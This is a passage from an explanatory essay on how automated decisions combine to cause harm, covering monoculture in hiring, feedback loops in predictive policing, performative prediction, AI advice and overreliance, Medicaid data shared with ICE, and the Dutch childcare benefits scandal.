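Other outcomes happen only if every decision is a yes. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten equally able students. Two can pay the fees from family money or a private scholarship, and eight need help. The financial aid office can't fund everyone, so it gives each of the ten the same chance of full aid. If that chance is 50 percent, the two with money can certainly attend, while each of the others has only that chance of being able to attend. The admissions office and the aid office have both treated the students equally. To judge the combined result, someone has to decide which students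 should count as similar for attending university, and the measures the two offices use may both be unsuitable.

The county's budgeting class has the same structure. To attend, a resident needs both an offer and a way to get there. Offering the class to everyone in Irene's position would look fair, but she would still have no bus to get to it.

### Selection in stages

Many organisations select people in stages, and each stage considers only those who got through the one before. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied employers that choose whom to interview and then whom to hire. They found that the whole process can fail a form of group fairness even when both stages satisfy it, and they identified conditions under which fair stages do make the whole process fair.

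The problem can be much worse when people's results depend on whom they are compared with. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that picks a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose the company works in pairs and promotes the better performer in each. Ana and Ben are equally good and equally likely to be picked. To support Ana, the company pairs her with an experienced mentor, while it pairs Ben with a beginner. Ben is almost always promoted and Ana almost never is, even though they had equal chances at the first stage and the manager judged each pair honestly, perhaps without knowing how the company had formed it. A company could also use the same pairing to hold Ana back deliberately.

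Unfairness builds up gradually over simple repeated decisions, but in a selection process like this one, two stages are enough to make one person always succeed and an equally good person always fail.

The company could test both stages together, which would catch cases like Ana's, but it would need to repeat the test whenever it changed its rules for pay or promotion. Dwork and colleagues propose designing the first stage so that similar people are likely to end up with similar teammates. The designers of that stage then need to know only what kinds of rules later managers may use. This is a form of interface contract that lets the company change the second stage within agreed limits.

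The county also makes this kind of comparison when it ranks applicants within each district. Irene was 38th in a district with 34 visits. Someone with the same needs and the same rank could get a visit in the district that received the extra hours, even if the county ranked the residents of both districts perfectly.

Even the order of a list can make outcomes unfair. Dwork and Ilvento describe a bank that fairly rates loan applicants by their chance of repaying. Loan officers see only these ratings, but the software lists the applications alphabetically by surname. If the money runs out, Adams and Alvarez are more likely to have received a loan than Zhang and Zou. Shuffling the list would fix this.

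Some of these problems have no fix. Suppose a college has 100 places and needs 50 students who pay full fees to cover its costs. The applicants are 50 people who can pay and 250 equally talented people who can't. The college has to admit everyone in the first group, which leaves room for only a fifth of the second. No admissions procedure can be individually fair by talent while the college keeps this budget rule.

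### Rejected by everyone

The decisions discussed so far have been independent unless one directly affected another. Decisions can also go wrong together because they come from the same model or the same data.

Suppose three employers each use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all three. If the errors are independent, all three tools reject 0.8 percent of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 8 people. If the tools make exactly the same errors, they all reject 20 percent, or 200 people. There are 600 wrong rejections in both cases, but they are spread over 488 people in the first case and 200 in the second. An employer that checked only its own tool would find a 20 percent error rate either way.

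Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) wrote an early analysis of what they called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In their model, as summarised in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. Under plausible assumptions, there are cases in which each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own rankings. This is because a second, independent ranking adds information and may correct a mistake in the first. As with the clinics that each bought an AI scribe, the firms are worse off as a group even though each made a sensible choice.

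In 2022, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues named a related problem, outcome homogenization, in which people or groups are "exclusively receiving negative outcomes from all ML models they interact with" (quoted in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, 2025). They showed that it can happen even when the models share only some components. In 2023, Toups and colleagues reported homogeneous outcomes in machine-learning systems already in use.

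*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study to measure one vendor's decisions across many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and speed of thinking. For each client, it trained a model on the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants' game results stayed on file for 330 days, so pymetrics often ran different employers' models on the same results.

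On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. If four models each rejected that share independently, about 3 percent of people would be rejected by all four. The observed figure was 10 percent among people who applied to four positions. The researchers' baseline also accounts for differences in rejection rates between positions, and the observed rate was above it for every number of applications. They also report that 4 percent of those who applied to ten positions were rejected by all ten, but that is only about 20 of 522 people, whereas nearly 36,000 people applied to four.

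Some of this overlap would occur even without a shared vendor. If some applicants are less suited to most jobs, good screeners will tend to agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they couldn't separate correct agreement from shared error.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this to suggest that the excess in their own results may be distinctive to centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in ability that would lead separate employers to agree. A better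 comparison would follow the same real applicants through screening tools from different vendors.

Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its other models, which gave usable results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person, so no one was shut out completely. But when the researchers simulated people applying only to positions related to those they had actually chosen, each person had to make 25 applications before the share rejected from every position they applied to fell below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

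The same data show that checking only the combined result can also mislead. American regulators look for positions where one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's, and where chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which passes this test. But 10.6 percent of the individual positions that the researchers could examine failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9 percent of Black applicants' applications. Failing the test can be grounds for an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race, so the researchers probably missed some of the affected positions.

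### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan had earlier helped raise the concern as a co-author of the 2021 model.

Their main reply is that screening tools don't determine how many jobs there are. If 1,000 people apply for 300 jobs, 700 won't get one, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Someone rejected by one firm can also still be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired the people at the top of a shared ranking, the next firm hires the people just below them.

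In the example of the three screening tools, coinciding errors look worse because each tool has a fixed pass mark. With independent errors, 992 of the 1,000 qualified people pass at least one tool, compared with 800 when the errors coincide. But if the firms have only 300 jobs between them, the extra 192 people mostly gain an interview or a second look at their application. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a leading critic of monoculture, thinks a person gets a chance at the job by being considered by a human. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people rejected before that stage can still have had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can be good practice, but think it usually matters much less than getting the job.

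This reply is strong for jobs but weaker where the number of places isn't fixed. A bank can lend to everyone it expects to repay, and a benefit office may have to pay everyone who qualifies. If several lenders wrongly reject the same person, someone else doesn't necessarily get a loan instead. In the county service, the number of home-care visits is fixed each month, so an error in the triage score moves a visit from one resident to another. If rent support is open to everyone who qualifies, a shared error there only takes money away from people who should have it.

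Critics also worry that a shared model will reject the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good model responds to new skills and experience, though this is less reassuring if one year's rejection lowers the next year's score. They add that separate models can also reject the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top choice, so A and C get jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is still without a job.

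A shared model may be easier to correct, because an investigator has one ranking to examine instead of many that interact. The pymetrics study supports this. The researchers could trace people across employers and rerun old applications only because one company held the data and the models. But an investigator can still miss a problem by examining the wrong figures. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published selection rates for all applications combined and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny.

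A shared model can also be more accurate than any one firm's own, although several independent models may do better together. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Peng and Garg in which many firms use separate, equally accurate algorithms. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100 percent. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single shared algorithm combining all of these could do at least as well. They aren't sure this is practical, since competing firms would have to pool their tools.

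Another option is to keep some variety on purpose. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes proposals based on the fact that many models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals. Firms could choose different models from among these, or decide at random when the models' predictions about a person differ. The county could do something similar for residents close to the cut-off. With 34 visits in Irene's district, it could give visits to the first 29 people in the queue and allocate the other five by lottery among those in places 30 to 40. In September, Irene would have had a 45 percent chance of a visit. The county would help no more people, but Irene would no longer miss out every month because of a small, persistent error in her score.

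## Recommendation: how advice changes later data and decisions

A small error in Irene's score can last for years if the county's later data never contradict it. The county learns most about the residents it visits, and it uses the scores to choose whom to visit. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives. Advice can also do harm without affecting any later data, by changing what people look for before they decide.

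### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen from records of past incidents. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a force with one officer and two districts, north and south. An urn represents the records, with a red ball for each incident recorded in the north and a black ball for each one in the south. Every morning, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

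Suppose the two districts have equal crime, the officer finds one incident on every visit, and each district starts with one record. The first days might go like this:

| Day | Records in the north | Records in the south | Chance of a patrol in the north | Officer goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | North |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | North |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | South |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 60% | North |
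| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | North |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 71% | |

By the sixth morning the north has two and a half times as many records as the south. Someone who looked only at the records would think the software was right to favour the north. The south can catch up only if the officer goes there, which becomes less likely as the south's share of the records falls.

With equal crime, the north's share of patrols eventually settles at a random level, and the odds of each level depend only on the starting records. If each district starts with one record, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. With more starting records, the final share varies less and tends to stay close to the north's initial share of the records. In the data that Ensign and colleagues used, the two areas of Oakland with the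 most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If crime in those areas were equal, the first would keep getting about 62 percent of the patrols.

Now suppose a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in the north and 11 percent in the south. Splitting patrols in proportion to those rates would send 52.4 percent south, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the south eventually gets all of them. A rough calculation from the urn's average growth suggests that, if the districts start with equal records, the south's records must grow about 30-billion-fold before it gets even 90 percent of patrols. With a gap this small, the split in practice depends far more on luck and the starting records than on the eventual result.

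The drift is faster when the gap between areas is larger and when old data is discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in the two Oakland areas. Each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, much as real software discards old data. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the urn model ended up sending every patrol there. This evidence comes from proofs and simulations, not observations of a police force, and the model leaves out the possibility that patrols deter crime.

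### Data from outside the loop

Residents report crimes regardless of where the officer is. If reports and the officer's discoveries count equally, and both match the true crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the south 53.6 percent of patrols instead of 100. The researchers stress that reports can't remove the distortion entirely, but in this example reports remove nearly all of it. This result assumes that people in both districts are equally willing to call the police, and often they aren't.

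A force can also correct its records before the software uses them. If the officer goes north 90 percent of the time and crime is equal in the two districts, 90 of every 100 discoveries will be in the north. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90 percent of the north's discoveries and 10 percent of the south's, which leaves 9 from each. Reweighting, which gives each discovery less weight the more often the officer visits that district, corrects the same bias without discarding data. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs to a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, its predictions moved to around the correct split, though they still varied a lot.

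The same correction can work for triage, where an office examines people with low scores less often. Suppose 100 residents have high scores and 100 have low scores, and 20 in each group urgently need help. The office examines 80 of the high scorers and finds 16 in need, then examines 20 of the low scorers and finds 4. If it retrains the score on the cases it found, high scorers will seem four times as likely to need help. Dividing the cases found by the number of people examined gives the correct rate of 20 percent in both groups.

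This correction works only if the people examined are typical of their group. If the office examines only low scorers who complain, the corrected figure will still be wrong, and if it examines no low scorers, it will have no data on them to correct. Random checks solve both problems. The lottery for county residents near the cut-off would provide some of these checks, and the county could give two of its 34 monthly visits in Irene's district to people drawn at random from the whole queue. Those visits would sometimes go to people with less need than those who would otherwise have been visited, but without them the county might never discover whom its score overlooks. The problem also grows by itself if home-care visits count as contacts with the office, because each visit raises a resident's next score while Irene falls further behind.

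A large Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI, suggests that examining low scorers less can be safe. It assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises the results). In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists' reading work was 44 percent lower than under the standard method, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women rather than 5.0.

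Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, are better evidence of whether the low scorers were safe, because screening can find more cancers overall and still miss some in that group. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, their rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial only needed to show that AI support was no worse.

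A model can also improve on cancers found at screening without improving on interval cancers, the ones screening missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a model on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5 percent for the newer version and 45.0 percent for the older one. A developer who tested only on cancers found at screening would not have seen this difference.

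In their child-protection trial, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state, which included children nobody had investigated. Injury admissions fell when teams had the score, but the number of new reports to the agency did not clearly change. An evaluation based only on those reports could therefore have missed the benefit.

### Retraining until nothing changes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank may charge a borrower more interest because it predicts a default, and the higher payments then make a default more likely. Developers often respond to changing data by retraining their model, and the paper works out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model.

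Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the bank uses that model. The data are ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

distance from D(θ) to D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance from θ to θ′

The distance between two data distributions is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. A small ε means that similar models lead to similar data.

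Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. Let β be a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change, and let γ be the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single model if

ε < γ/β

Each round shrinks the distance to that model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. When ε is at or above γ/β, retraining may still settle, but in some cases it never does.

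A traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that recommends a small road to drivers leaving a concert. So many take it that it becomes congested. If the system then sends everyone to the main road, its new forecast may fail too. In a simple mathematical example by Perdomo and colleagues, retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever and are wrong every time.

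Even a model that settles may be bad for the people it affects. In a loan version of another of the paper's examples, 70 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate. Every 10 points by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50 percent add 2 points to the actual default rate, so ε is 0.2, well below γ/β, which is 1 here. The bank predicts 70 percent, charges more interest, and 74 percent default. It retrains and predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. The predictions soon settle at 75 percent, and 75 percent of the borrowers then default.

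Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because retraining would produce the same model. It is well calibrated, but 5 of every 100 borrowers default only because of how the bank used it.

They also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest prediction error after its own effects on the data. Here the optimal model predicts a default rate of 83.3 percent, and 76.7 percent of borrowers default. It overstates the risk because doing so causes extra defaults, which make the outcome easier to predict. The stable and optimal models are close when ε is small enough, but both are defined by prediction error. To find out whether borrowers are better off, the bank would have to count defaults under different lending policies.

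### Accurate predictions that do harm

Monitoring a model's accuracy can make a harmful policy look successful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The table shows the effect using invented survival rates.

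| Tumour | Six-month survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | Six-month survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |

The policy withdraws treatment from exactly the patients who benefit from it. Yet the model now separates the two groups better, because the gap in survival has grown from 20 to 40 percentage points.

Accuracy can also fall because a tool is working. Suppose doctors used to treat nobody for heart disease and now treat people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the treatment prevents those attacks, the predictions will look worse. The same can happen when schools use graduation-risk scores to decide which students to help. Retraining on the new data could then do harm, because the new model might rate the people who were successfully helped as low-risk and cause them to lose that help.

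The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a simple case with one treatment, two kinds of patient and a history of treating either everyone or no one. That is enough to show that we can't tell whether people are better off just from a rise or fall in accuracy.

### Advice that ends the search

Advice can also affect a decision directly, without retraining. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model someone who receives AI advice, chooses how much more information to gather, and then acts. Gross utility is the value of the final action, such as the benefit to a patient, and net utility is that value minus the effort of gathering information. The decision-maker is perfectly rational and maximises net utility.

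In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients who may be in one of three states. Treatment helps severe cases a lot and mild cases a little, but it harms patients with a third condition. The table applies the example's probabilities to 1,000 patients.

| State | Patients | Value of treating each one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
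| Treatment is harmful | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |

Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding. Gross utility from treatment is 364 and the tests cost 244, so net utility is 120. The AI then identifies every severe case without error. The doctor treats those patients and no longer finds it worthwhile to test the others. With no testing costs, net utility rises to 300, but gross utility falls from 364 to 300, or about 17.6 percent. Fourteen more severe patients get treatment and nine patients avoid harmful treatment, but 133 mild patients miss treatment that would have helped them.

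Testing was worth the effort when it could find both severe and mild cases. Once the AI had found the severe ones, finding the mild ones alone wasn't worth the effort. A warning against overreliance would not prevent this loss, because the AI was never wrong and the doctor didn't trust it too much.

If the doctor spends the saved effort on other patients, the clinic may do more good in total despite the loss.

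Chen and colleagues also prove when advice can't lower gross utility in their model. Let G(μ) be the gross utility the doctor achieves when starting from belief μ. Advice replaces μ with one of several new beliefs whose average is μ. If G is convex, meaning it never curves downwards, the average of G over the new beliefs is at least G(μ), so no advice can lower gross utility. If G isn't convex, then for some starting belief, some advice with just two possible messages lowers gross utility.

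G is always convex if there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy. Advice can then make illness seem more or less likely, but it can't draw attention from one question to another. With Shannon's standard measure of information costs, G is also convex when the task is to categorize cases correctly, if there are at most three categories or a correct answer is worth the same in each. When there are four categories with different stakes, advice can draw attention towards a routine category and away from urgent ones. In Chen and colleagues' example, this lowers gross utility by only about 0.6 percent.

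Advice that fully reveals the state can't hurt either, because further searching would add nothing. But when advice reveals the state only partly, improving it can first lower gross utility and then raise it. These theorems all show what can happen to a rational decision-maker, but they don't estimate how often real offices lose useful checks.

The county's recommender could have a similar effect. A caseworker who wasn't sure what to offer Irene might ask how she gets around, but may not think the question is worth the time if the recommender has already listed plausible services.

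### How people respond to advice

Real people can also trust advice too much, which the model by Chen and colleagues rules out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers chose the error rate and used no real AI, so these figures measure how people react to advice they believe comes from AI, not how often a product misleads them.

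Doctors in a more realistic simulation benefited overall. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors question AI-simulated patients in 260 difficult consultations. An assistant listened to some of these and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations. With its help, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent without it. The comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit, because doctors without it could not look anything up. The paper's affiliations also include the company that makes the assistant.

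When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 percent of cases. Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 38.8 percent, presumably because some cases are misleading for everyone. The 17-point gap is a better estimate of overreliance than the 55.8 percent figure, but it could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7 percent longer with the assistant, so it apparently didn't lead doctors to stop looking for a diagnosis early, perhaps because it suggested further questions as well as answers.

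Financial incentives also seem to affect how people use AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong. When money was at stake, they asked for advice much less often and withheld judgement more often.

The best evidence from real decisions comes from Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial, in which the score appears to have improved the search by shifting the teams' attention. In their notes, teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". Their discussions were not significantly shorter. When they sent an investigator, the investigator was 5.1 points more likely to find an injured child, from a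 base of 6 percent. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those whose notes expressed uncertainty.

The score didn't replace the teams' own inquiries, possibly because it summarised only a family's history and the workers knew it left out the new allegation. Another possible reason is that the teams heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score. The trial didn't test other arrangements, so it can't show which of these mattered. The county could easily test whether the order matters by showing some caseworkers the recommender's list only after they had written down what the resident needed and why, then comparing how often they and the other caseworkers asked about transport.

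## Three public systems: combination, faulty part or deliberate policy

The county service is invented, but real public agencies have harmed hundreds of thousands of people with joined records, risk scores and automatic demands for money. To support the claim that useful parts can form a harmful whole, a case must meet three conditions: every part was beneficial and lawful, no part was plainly defective, and nobody chose the harmful use. A good test of a defective part could have prevented the harm. If officials chose the harmful use, the system did what they wanted, and the argument is about their policy. Irene's lost visit meets all three conditions. The American, Dutch and Australian cases each fail at least one, though they show how much the connections between parts can add to a harm.

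### Medicaid addresses and deportation

The states and a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), jointly run Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. CMS collects members' information for administration, oversight and program integrity, according to its notice (CMS, 2025). The records include some people who are in the country unlawfully, partly because Medicaid pays for their emergency care.

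Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, wants the same addresses to find people it can deport. ICE had promised not to use them, a policy that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traces back to at least 2013 in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of August 2025. The court also notes that CMS had publicly promised to use patients' information only to run its health programmes.

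Both policies changed in 2025. On 13 June, CMS transferred data from California, Illinois and Washington, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Announces Policy of Sharing Medicaid Data* (2025). On 9 July, CMS signed an agreement giving ICE direct access to databases with records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

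ICE can also use such addresses in ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting), an app built by the data analysis company Palantir. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described how the app works, based on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. The app maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each one and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. It receives addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, and from other sources. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be.

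The confidence score rates an address, not whether ICE may lawfully detain the person who lives there. If the map includes a lawful resident by mistake, a more accurate address helps officers find the wrong person. Improving one part of the system can therefore increase the harm from an error in another.

### The January transfer

Twenty-two states eventually joined a lawsuit to stop the sharing. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria barred ICE from using the suing states' data for immigration enforcement, because the agencies had apparently reversed a longstanding policy without weighing what it would do to Medicaid. The agencies then wrote down their reasons. In December, a second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) from the same court let them share immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, but only for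 people not lawfully living in the country. CMS could not share those details if it couldn't separate them from protected information.

CMS may not have been able to meet this condition. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* had warned that if CMS's data resemble the data researchers receive, nobody can use them to identify people who are in the country unlawfully. The State of California's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reports the government's explanation that CMS instead sent ICE data on people its database listed as non-citizens, a category that also includes green card holders and others living in the country lawfully.

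One dataset, transferred on 7 January 2026, covered millions of people, and another, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. The government agreed in April to pause its use of the states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*), and Chhabria suspended the sharing in late May. ICE was supposed to delete any data it should not have received.

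It had trouble doing so. In July, according to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent the January dataset a second time while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted that file. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the original. An ICE official declared that he knew of no more copies but said it was technically difficult to be sure every version had been found.

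The states then revealed that ICE had also passed the dataset to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat. Palantir told NPR that the data "was purged pursuant to government instruction" and that it doesn't store customers' data or use them for its own purposes. When the states asked for proof, the government replied that the file had been deleted from the chat and handed over a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. The reply and transcript support Palantir's account but don't independently confirm it.

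There is no public evidence that ICE used the January dataset to find anyone. The government told the states that, as of 13 March, none of their Medicaid data had entered ICE's enforcement databases, and the ICE official said the re-sent file had not been used for law enforcement. Both statements are compatible with the report that ELITE draws on HHS addresses, because 28 states never sued and ICE had access to the databases before the first injunction.

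On 3 September 2026, Chhabria ruled that ICE cannot have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to negotiate over people with temporary forms of protection, such as those who arrived as children. In a separate case, a New York judge declined to block a wider HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, so the decision doesn't settle whether the plan is lawful.

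### Reasons for and against joining the records

The government's legal argument for sharing addresses is strong. Under a federal statute, information in any agency's records about the identity and location of non-citizens "shall be made available" to immigration authorities on request, and Judge Chhabria thought Congress could hardly have been clearer. ICE also argued that it needs current addresses to enforce the law, and that claims of reliance on the old promise deserve little weight when they come from people in the country unlawfully. Chhabria found this reasoning thin but sufficient.

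Another reason HHS has given is to reserve benefits for those lawfully entitled to them. MyAttorneyUSA's *Basic Medicaid Data Can Be Shared With ICE* (2026) cites a study that puts emergency Medicaid at less than 1 percent of the programme's spending, so the possible savings there are small. An eligibility check also wouldn't require CMS to give anyone's address to deportation officers.

Governments also have broader reasons to join their records. In March 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos", directing agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. Two offices that can't see each other's records may both pay the same claim. Joined records could also help an office find people who qualify for help but have never applied.

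Schwartz and Trujillo (2026), in *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, object to the consolidation as a whole. They describe three waves: access for the Department of Government Efficiency (a cost-cutting team), sharing with ICE, and attempts to purge state voter rolls. They argue that combining the data people must hand over to pay taxes, receive benefits and vote leads to mistakes and abuse, and discourages people from taking part in public life. They also call the consolidation unlawful, which is too sweeping for Medicaid, where the court found that the law clearly authorises some of the sharing. They point out that Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 partly because computers had made such abuses worse, but that act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents.

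Fear of this data sharing may keep people from getting care. In a 2025 KFF and New York Times survey, 51 percent of immigrant adults were at least somewhat concerned that health providers or officials might pass their information to immigration authorities. The survey came before the public notice of the new policy, so it can't measure the policy's effect. State officials and health providers testified in support of one side of a lawsuit that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and using less emergency and preventive care, though these witnesses were also in the best position to notice such changes.

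Access to ELITE is also a concern. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that new deportation officers could use ELITE before passing background checks, and that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the app. The report relies on five ICE officials, one of whom said that some of the new officers should never have been hired. Neither the department nor Palantir answered requests for comment.

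Most of this case doesn't fit the claim about composition. ICE wanted the addresses to find and deport people, so the system is working as its owners intend when ICE uses them that way. People disagree about whether that is a harm. Contextual integrity helps explain why it feels like a betrayal to patients. The January transfer was an error in one step, which anyone could have found by comparing CMS's filter with the court's order.

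The effect on lawful patients fits the claim better. A mother with a green card who stays away from a clinic loses care that the government still allows her. Neither the health database nor ELITE caused this by itself. But the effect was foreseeable, and in August 2025 Chhabria faulted the agencies for not considering the disruption to Medicaid before they acted.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

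In the Netherlands, the state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, and parents must later show that they paid for the care. From 2013, the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

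The model had an unlawful input. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the tax office had assessed applicants' risk partly by whether they were Dutch citizens, and called this discriminatory. The tax office had also kept the second nationalities of 1.4 million Dutch citizens years after it should have deleted them. The authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

But the model only influenced which parents the staff examined. Others became suspects without it, because a fraud team investigated childcare agencies and suspected all of their customers. A separate rule, which officials called "all or nothing", determined the size of a family's debt. If parents could not account for part of the cost, they had to repay the benefit for the whole year.

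Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,000 and a mother is meant to pay €2,000, but she pays only €1,500. If the benefit shrank in proportion to the missing payment, she would owe about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would owe the full €10,000. Over several years, such debts could reach tens of thousands of euros. The tax office also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them an affordable payment plan.

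Appeals gave little protection. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee described long delays and incomplete files, and concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, the tax office and the administrative courts, as well as parliament, which had passed a strict law with no exception for hardship. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

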